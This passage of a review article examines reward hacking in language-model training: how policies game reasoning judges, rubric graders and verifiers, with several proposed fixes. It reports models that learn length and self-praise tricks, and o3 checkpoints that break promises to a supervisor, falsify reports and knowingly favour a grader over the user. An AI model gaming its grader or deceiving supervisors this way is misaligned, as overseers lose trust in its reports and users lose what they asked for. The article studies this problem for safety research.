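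Fine-tuning did not have a consistent effect either. Huang and colleagues' own verifier accepted 12.3% of fake answers before fine-tuning and 18.8% after. General-Verifier, which was fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Math base model, accepted 7.7%, while Qwen's chat model from the same base accepted 23.7%. A verifier's training data may matter more than whether it reasons. xVerify's 43,000 training examples include answers from 15 models to questions from 17 benchmarks, with final answers rewritten using more than 1,000 patterns. That variety could have trained it to ignore surface features. Huang and colleagues' own verifier was trained on judgements on only 1,000 questions.

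Training does not make every non-reasoning verifier robust. Omni-Judge, a specialised maths verifier that gives its verdict before its justification, accepted 14.3% of the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, more than General-Verifier did. Neither robustness study trained a reasoning and a non-reasoning verifier from the same base model on the same examples. That comparison exists for pairwise judging, between RRM and DirectJudge.

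Chance also affects the training results. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, ten runs with the same judge differed only in their random seeds, and the policy learned to game the judge in five of them. If a verifier had that weakness, a single run would fail to reveal it half the time. Huang and colleagues report only one policy-training run with xVerify, on one dataset, so xVerify's near-zero attack rates are stronger evidence of robustness than its clean training curve. The failure of their fine-tuned verifier is less likely to be due to chance, because it happened on all three datasets they tried.

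## What have developers reported about reasoning judges in their own training?

Several AI developers have described the judges they use to train their own models. Their reports cover larger systems than the experiments above, and some mention models gaming the judge and attempts to fix this. The reports rarely compare a reasoning judge with a non-reasoning one trained on the same data, so they are better evidence of the problems that arise at scale than of whether reasoning prevents them.

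### Overconfident labels in Constitutional AI

In an early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters to be harmless without using human labels for harmfulness. A language model read two answers to a provocative prompt, along with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and chose the less harmful answer. They trained a scalar reward model on its 182,831 choices and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, then used the reward model to score the policy's answers. The reasoning judge therefore never scored the policy directly, but its errors could still affect the policy through the reward model's training data.

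The version without reasoning used the judge's probabilities as labels. If the judge gave answer A a 70% chance of being the less harmful one, the reward model learned to predict 70%. These probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

In the other version, the judge reasoned step by step before giving a probability. Its reasoning usually named the preferred answer, so the probability was close to 0% or 100% even when the two answers were similar. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more.

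The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. To predict a preference with probability p, a reward model needs a reward gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) between the two answers, which is 4.6 for a label of 99%, 1.4 for 80% and 0.4 for 60%. The limits therefore reduce how much reward a policy can gain from any feature that the labels favour. They do not restore the lost uncertainty, because an obvious choice and a close one both end up at 60%. Averaging over several chains of thought can restore some of it. In a static test, Bai and colleagues found that averaging five made the judge slightly more accurate.

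Too much training still led to over-optimisation. Some policies responded too harshly to harmful requests, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts. A judge that compares two answers to one prompt can't detect repetition across prompts, just as the creative-writing judges could not detect that most stories began with the same line. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help, but they did not measure the improvement.

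Crowdworkers rated the policy trained on the reasoning judge's labels slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the policy trained on the direct-scoring judge's labels. Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes human ratings. However, the judges in this comparison also differed in their training. The reasoning judge was an assistant already trained on human feedback, while the other was a pretrained model without that training.

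### A judge that reads the safety rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a judge that can consult OpenAI's written safety rules. OpenAI used it at two stages in training its o-series reasoning models. First, a model answered prompts with the relevant rules in its instructions, and the judge filtered its reasoning and answers. OpenAI fine-tuned the policy on the examples that passed, with the rules removed from the prompts so that the policy would learn to recall them. The judge then provided rewards during reinforcement learning.

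Giving a judge the real rules could help it detect an invented one, such as the false policy in the Llama model's refusals. But access to the rules does not guarantee detection, since the gold judge accepted that policy even though its own instructions contained no such rule.

OpenAI's evidence is that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on benchmarks of both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This suggests o1 did not learn to game its safety judge in the simplest way, by refusing everything. But these models differ in much more than their judges, and results for a finished model do not show whether the judge's scores and the quality of the answers diverged during training. An error in how the judge interpreted the rules could also affect both stages of training, because the judge chose the examples as well as giving the rewards.

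### Judges that favour length

The Chinese developer MiniMax had trouble with a judge that preferred long answers. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a generative judge, which writes its verdict as text, but does not specify whether it reasons first. For questions with a known answer, the judge grades how well the policy's answer agrees with the known one on a five-point scale. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, it compares the policy's answer with a reference answer.

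The developers tried to remove the judge's preference for length before training the policy. They varied the length and quality of the judge's training examples, added examples designed to fool it, and changed its architecture. These measures often failed once the policy began training, so the developers monitored the policy for answers that grew longer without becoming more successful, and recalibrated the judge whenever they found this. They also clipped and normalised the rewards to limit the effect of extreme scores. They give no figures for how well these later steps worked. The failure of the earlier measures is further evidence that tests on fixed answers can miss problems that appear during training.

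NVIDIA also saw length grow, for a different reason. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its developers trained a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters as a pairwise judge. The judge discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Training uses GRPO with this reward:

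reward = −(error in first score + error in second score + error in ranking) − 10 if the format is wrong

If the labels are 4, 2 and a ranking of 2, and the judge predicts 5, 2 and a ranking of 1, its reward is −2. A perfect judgement earns 0. The reward depends on the numbers and the format, so nothing checks the written reasoning.

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so to save computation the developers arrange the answers in a circle and compare each with the next, which takes 16. Each answer is shown first in one comparison and second in another, and its reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If two answers have equal scores, the ranking breaks the tie.

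During training, the policy's output grew rapidly, mostly in its chain of thought. NVIDIA's developers distinguish this from reward hacking because the judge sees only the final answer, so it cannot reward reasoning for its length. A policy could still use the extra reasoning to find answers that exploit the judge. The developers' main concern was that the extra reasoning was wasteful, since these prompts seldom need much.

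They therefore adjusted each reward for length. Within each group, the shortest chain of thought got a weight of 1, the longest got 0, and the others fell in between. The developers subtracted the group's average weight and added half the result to the reward. For three answers with reasoning of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens, the adjustments would be +0.25, 0 and −0.25. The final answers got a similar adjustment. The shortest chain of thought and the shortest answer could each add another 0.5, but only if the judge's score was in the top fifth of the group. Output became about 30% shorter during training with no loss of accuracy.

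Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge may also help keep that reasoning a faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding a chain of thought directly may make it less faithful. Some pressure on the reasoning remains even when the judge sees only the answer, and NVIDIA's adjustment applies directly to the reasoning, though only to its length.

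### Larger policies and larger judges

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a later NVIDIA report, comes closest to addressing whether reasoning judges resist gaming in practice. Larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the judge, especially when the judge was smaller or less capable. Reasoning judges helped, but substantial failures remained. The developers do not describe these failures or say how common they were. The finding about larger policies is consistent with the results of Raychev and colleagues, whose largest policy was the first to over-optimise against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

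NVIDIA responded by building a larger judge from the Ultra model and training it on more data. This judge can also follow written principles. When given several, it assesses the answers against each before giving overall scores, and only the overall scores serve as rewards. After each round of policy training, the developers look for weaknesses on internal chat benchmarks and collect data to address them. They can then change the principles without retraining the judge.

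Basing the judge and the policy on the same model may be a drawback, because judges tend to give higher scores to models that behave like themselves and may share those models' blind spots. The policy trained with this judge is a chat specialist, one of more than ten specialised teachers that the final model learns to imitate. If the chat specialist learned a trick for gaming the judge, the final model could learn it too.

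For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a new version of this judge with a penalty for long reasoning. The penalty and a method for generating several tokens at once made policy training much faster. The penalty could also have made the judge easier to game, since judges with shorter distilled reasoning did worse in the Meta and Yale study. That result may not apply here, because those judges copied reasoning of different lengths from a teacher, while NVIDIA penalised length during the judge's own training.

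Developers also differ in how they turn comparisons into rewards. Other examples are *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which uses the same kind of judge as Nemotron 3 Nano, and *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes a model from the online retailer Shopee.

| Report | What the judge compares each answer with | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| *MiniMax-M1*, open-ended tasks | A reference answer | −1, 0 or 1 |
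| *Each Prompt Matters* | A reference answer | 1 if at least as good, otherwise 0 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Two other answers in the group | Average helpfulness score, adjusted for length |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Every other answer in the group | Combined helpfulness scores, adjusted for length |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | One answer from Gemma 4 31B | Average score across the criteria of a rubric |

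Shopee's reward has only two values, so a deceptive answer cannot earn more than an honest one that matches the reference. But if every answer in a group matches the reference, the rewards tie, and a method such as GRPO learns nothing from that group. Shopee's judge, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, stays fixed throughout policy training, whereas MiniMax recalibrates its judge when the policy starts to exploit it.

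### The missing comparison

NVIDIA's developers report that reasoning judges help, based on experience with systems far larger than those in the controlled studies. But without a matched non-reasoning judge for comparison, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from reasoning. The judge for Nemotron 3 Nano had 235 billion parameters and extensive training, either of which could have made it harder to game.

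*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites earlier research in which generative judges generalised better than Bradley–Terry reward models. Those scalar models differ from reasoning judges both in how they produce a score and in whether they reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. ByteDance claims that its reasoning verifier is harder to game, but it also reports no comparison of policies trained with and without reasoning in the verifier.

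The repairs are similarly hard to assess because NVIDIA changed the judge's size, training data and use of principles together, and the report doesn't make clear which change mattered most. Developers also tend to check for problems they already know about. They can easily measure length, but they might miss a false claim in an answer unless somebody reads it.

### Policies that reason about their grader

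Training reinforces any answer that scores well, so a policy can learn to game a judge without having a model of the judge. More capable policies may also infer what the judge rewards and answer accordingly. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 policies were too weak to manipulate a judge this way.

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a test for this behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader here is any automated process that scores the model's output. While the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so the researchers had to make the two goals conflict:

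1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the user or developer prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how often each one showed the behaviour.

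The difference between the two rates shows whose preference the model follows. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but some models recognised such prompts as a test and chose the user's preference because they expected graders to reward that. Describing only the grader's preference did not work either, because a model might conclude that users shared it.

The researchers first tried the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on neutral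 matters, such as which quotation marks to use, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When the documents contrasted two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behaviour changed much less over the run.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

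| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so the larger change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. Fine-tuning on those documents nearly stopped the broken promises, even though they also claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

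The model sometimes reasoned explicitly about graders. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model recognised that a grader would reward even numbers and chose to satisfy the grader. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading a policy's chain of thought would miss some of this behaviour.

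Training a model to game its tests strengthened the effect. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The results don't show why a model tries to please its grader. It might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that a model may write about its grader without saying why it wants to please it.

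The documents described an automated code grader, and the researchers did not vary whether it reasoned, so their results cannot show whether a reasoning judge would make a policy more or less reward-seeking. The results do suggest that repairing a judge has limits. If developers correct an error that a reward-seeking policy has exploited, the policy may learn only that the judge now rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues warn that the policy's tendency to follow the grader could remain.

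## Do rubrics, stronger judges and retraining reduce gaming?

A stronger judge makes rubric rewards harder to game. But in the main experiment on this, other judges still preferred the untrained model's answers, probably because the rubrics left out much of what makes an answer good. Updating the judge during policy training has prevented a collapse, at least on maths problems. Researchers have tested several other fixes only on fixed sets of answers, which cannot show how well a judge resists gaming as the policy changes.

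### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric replaces one broad verdict with several narrow ones. Each criterion has a weight w, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets g to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

reward = [ Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria ] / Σ |w| over all criteria

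Here is an invented rubric for the 100-word apology to a neighbour, with verdicts on two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises for the noise | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers to make amends | +3 | No | Yes |
| Runs over 100 words | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7 | (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8 |

A policy can game this reward in two ways. If the judge accepts "I hope we can stay on good terms" as an offer to make amends, answer A's reward rises to 1.0 although the answer is no better. The rubric also has no criterion for sincerity, so a cold form letter could earn full marks even from a judge that makes no mistakes.

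### A weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b. The gold judge, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the training and gold rewards comes from the judges.

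On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors favoured the policy. It wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria, about twice as many as gpt-oss-120b, and 19.8% of science criteria, about four times as many.

To track gaming during training, the researchers checked each policy every 25 steps on 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share of those criteria's weight that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and all three members reject criteria with a weight of 8, the rate is 40%. The measure probably understates gaming because a criterion counts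 as exploited only if all three reject it.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rate under GPT-4o-mini is more informative than its level, because a judge that often credits criteria by mistake will have a high rate before the policy has learned anything. Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward also climbed steeply while the panel's reward levelled off, so the judge's errors supplied much of the late gain in training reward. With gpt-oss-120b, the two rewards rose together. When the researchers repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again rose by about 25 points.

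An outside benchmark, HealthBench, supports this result. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to grade responses to medical conversations against physician-written rubrics. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other policy improved until about step 350 and then held its score.

The experiment does not test whether reasoning helps. Although gpt-oss-120b reasons at length before it replies, GPT-4o-mini also had to write an explanation before each verdict. The judges also differ in training and accuracy, and there was only one run for each combination of judge and field.

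A larger judge is not always stronger. In Wang's experiment with school maths problems, three non-reasoning judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored answers from the same small policy. Late in training, the Qwen2.5 judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were usually fooled less (rank correlation −0.69 over 12 pairs of policy and judge).

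### Three kinds of error

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four main runs by type of mistake. The examples below are invented and all use the criterion "Tells the patient to stop taking the drug and call a doctor".

| Error | Share of cases | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | "Call your doctor." |
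| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "This reaction can be dangerous." |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | "Ask a pharmacist about a lower dose." |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The stronger judge therefore seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent some errors of the first kind, but the researchers did not try it.

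### A warning sign that needs no second judge

The panel is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each prompt. Then they measured how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric and without it. The self-internalization gap is

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

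If the two averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards 0 as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no signal to stop. But stopping at the right time helped only modestly. Across the three policy sizes in the medical test, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81% of panel reward, while choosing it by the gap lost at most 0.13%.

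The gap cannot reveal a bad rubric, because it compares the policy with answers written to satisfy that rubric.

### Why judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model

Under gpt-oss-120b, the policy really did meet more of the rubrics' criteria. When the panel used the rubrics to compare medical answers, it preferred the trained policy's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

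| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weights may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or that something is absent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or padded. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the explanation next by changing the weights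 or adding negative criteria.

The rubric-free verdict also depends on the judges' instructions, which listed conciseness as a quality to score and told them to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Other instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained model. No people compared the answers.

Quality still fell less with a stronger judge. In science, overall quality fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.31 with gpt-oss-120b. In the Meta and Yale study, rubrics likewise failed to stop policies from gaming a non-reasoning judge.

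### Some weaknesses take hundreds of steps to appear

How long a test must run depends on the weakness. To study this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge weaknesses by adding 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They used the score without the bonus as the gold score. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health.

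The policy learned to exploit the self-praise bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Training with the bonus could make the policy much worse. On HealthBench, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it.

The timing depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers and below 1 if it is more common in failed ones. These are the results for the instruction-following prompts:

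| Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Training rewards good answers, so a feature that comes with them spreads early, while one that mostly comes with poor answers spreads more slowly. A 400-step test would have missed the self-praise problem completely, and the two settings where no gaming appeared might have shown it in a longer run.

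### Too many rules at once

Judges often apply a list of rules in a single pass. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that this changes their verdicts. They gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for how its models should behave. Each judge first decided whether an answer broke any of the rules, then checked each rule separately. If a judge finds a violation in the separate checks, it should also have found one in the first check.

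In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the answer suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as breaking the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given all 57. Liao and colleagues found a similar lapse in gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge in the Meta and Yale study. An answer told a slightly drunk person to take over driving from someone drunker. The judge flagged a possible breach when it was given only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but approved the answer when it was given the full list.

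The two procedures disagreed on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Depending on the judge, judges read 65–79% of the rules significantly differently inside the full list, nearly always more leniently. They added up their verdicts correctly within a single pass, so the inconsistency came from how they read each rule.

The conversations have no agreed correct verdicts, so the separate checks may be wrong. False alarms also become more likely as the number of checks grows. If each check wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 4% with two checks and 68% with 57. Some of the growing disagreement could therefore come from the separate checks being too strict.

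Requiring the judges to record a verdict on every rule before the final one did not reliably help, as three became more consistent and two became less so. Further training worked better. GRPO training that rewarded Gemma-4-31B for final verdicts that matched its own separate checks reduced its inconsistency on new conversations from 71% to 38%. The average length of its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens. The training changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, compared with 36.4% of its verdicts on the full list.

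Rewriting the rules also improved consistency. Gemma-4-31B revised them to remove ambiguity and searched for cases that were still unclear. The two best versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent and only 4% newly inconsistent. Both included rules about which other rules take priority.

All these tests used fixed conversations. Liao and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the judges, so it is unknown whether a more consistent judge is harder to game. The problem may be smaller for typical rubrics. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges mark medical criteria one at a time instead of together, the judges' agreement with medical experts changed by less than 1.5 points. A criterion that requires a specific fact leaves less room for interpretation than a rule such as "Be warm".

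### Training a judge on its own failures

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. Their method, REFORM, works on scalar reward models:

1. Select the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks correctly by the widest margin, since earlier work suggests these influence it most.
2. Have a policy that follows the desired preferences write a new version of the better answer. At each step, choose from its likely next tokens one that lowers the reward. The result should be a good answer with a bad score.
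3. Have a policy trained on reversed preferences write a new version of the worse answer, this time choosing tokens that raise the reward. The result should be a bad answer with a good score.
4. Keep the new answers that make the reward model rank a pair wrongly, add them to the training data with the correct label, and retrain.

Simple edits and prompting a language model rarely produced good answers with low scores, which suggests finding such answers requires access to the reward model. The method added about 10% to the training data. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

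The robustness test changed the answers in four fixed ways: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. On average, these changes reduced the retrained model's accuracy less than the original's, although the retrained model did slightly worse with capital letters. Pathmanathan and Huang also used the retrained model for best-of-16 sampling, PPO and offline DPO. Gemini rated the resulting answers slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward model.

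That is limited evidence about over-optimisation. The PPO runs used early stopping, best-of-16 sampling applies little optimisation pressure, and in offline DPO the reward model never scores the policy's later answers. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim to have found every failure. The examples that Zhao and colleagues used to repair their verifier are similarly limited, because they covered one known kind of bad answer.

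### Rewarding a judge for good reasons

A judge choosing between two answers can often guess the right one, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge reasoned well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with maths, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer. When models compared pairs of answers, they frequently chose correctly but gave a flawed critique.

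Wang, Liu and colleagues address this in pairwise reasoning judges by multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the judge's reasons. The score is higher when the reasons that match the experts' come earlier. For each matching reason, they calculate the share of matches among the judge's reasons up to and including that one. They then add these shares and divide by the number of expert reasons. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and two of the judge's match. If the matches are the judge's first and third reasons, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If they are its fourth and fifth, the score is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one expert reason, so a single vague remark can't count several times.

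The reward must still include the verdict, because when the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

With both parts, the 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, a static test of difficult comparisons, while the judge rewarded only for verdicts scored 75.7%. Training with both parts also raised the share of the experts' reasons that the judge gave by 12 points on data like its training set, but by only 1.4 points, to 25.3%, on a separate creative-writing set. Verdict-only training reduced the share on the creative-writing set to 16.8%, so outside the training data the method mainly prevented a decline. The method also requires experts to explain their preferences, which limits how far developers can scale it.

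This remedy has been tested in policy training, where it raised creative-writing scores. But Wang, Liu and colleagues report only final scores, and without gold scores from several points in the run, it is unclear whether over-optimisation began later or did less damage.

### Several judges instead of one

Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Zhou's maths experiment, a policy learned to satisfy three judges at once without becoming more accurate. Yue and Vance used GRPO to train two models against a majority vote of five judges. After 120 steps, the models had still learned to refuse questions about 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had previously known.

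Very few verdicts caused this loss. Among the 750 training questions, each model correctly answered only 12 about such capitals, and the majority vote rejected ten or eleven of those answers. In another test, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on these 12 answers by hand. The Llama model refused 5% of the capitals in new questions when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Mistakes with no pattern did little harm beyond the questions they concerned. Finding one category that a judge consistently gets wrong may therefore be more useful than adding judges that share the error.

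Using no judge worked better here. Yue and Vance sampled many answers from the untrained model, then rewarded the trained one for giving the most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" where the samples disagreed. On new questions, this produced about the same reward as training with the answer key, and the models lost only about one in ten of the capitals. The method needs short answers that a program can match, so it would not work for essays.

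### Updating the judge during training

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the judge at every step of policy training, so that it keeps up with the policy's changing answers. Their judge is a non-reasoning reward model that scores one maths answer at a time and sees the reference answer. After each GRPO update, they use a rule-based program to find a correct answer among the policy's latest ones. Another language model changes it so that it ends in a wrong result, and the program confirms that it is wrong. The judge then trains on the pair with the loss

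loss = −ln σ( R(correct answer) − R(altered answer) )

which falls as the judge scores the correct answer further above the altered one. Such programs miss many correct answers, but that matters little here because the method needs only one it can trust.

Under continued optimisation against a fixed judge, the policy's accuracy on a standard maths benchmark fell sharply around step 120, from 58% to below 52%. With the updated judge, there was no such drop, and accuracy reached 58.05%. The method depends on a program that can identify correct answers, so it does not carry over directly to open-ended tasks.

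*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an approach that could work without one. It keeps the reward model and adds penalties as training goes on. A separate language model checks the policy's recent answers for signs of gaming, concentrating on those that training is reinforcing. It writes each pattern it finds as a negative rubric criterion, and a judge checks later answers against that criterion. This approach can respond to tricks that nobody predicted, but only if the language model recognises them. It might have missed the invented policies in the Meta and Yale study, which deceived both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

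Debate keeps the judge fixed and trains an opponent for the policy instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic argues against the policy's maths answers before a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy quickly learned to game the judge when trained without the critic, but with the critic it reached a higher peak accuracy and kept it through many further steps. Accuracy was measured against known correct answers, so the improvement does not depend on another model's grading. But the critic's reward also depends on the judge, and without limits on the policy and the critic, the critic can learn to game the judge too.

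Updating the judge has a similar risk. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on a less visible form of gaming. It also reports that judges trained only on the model's own signals are often unreliable, and concludes that they still need human preference data.
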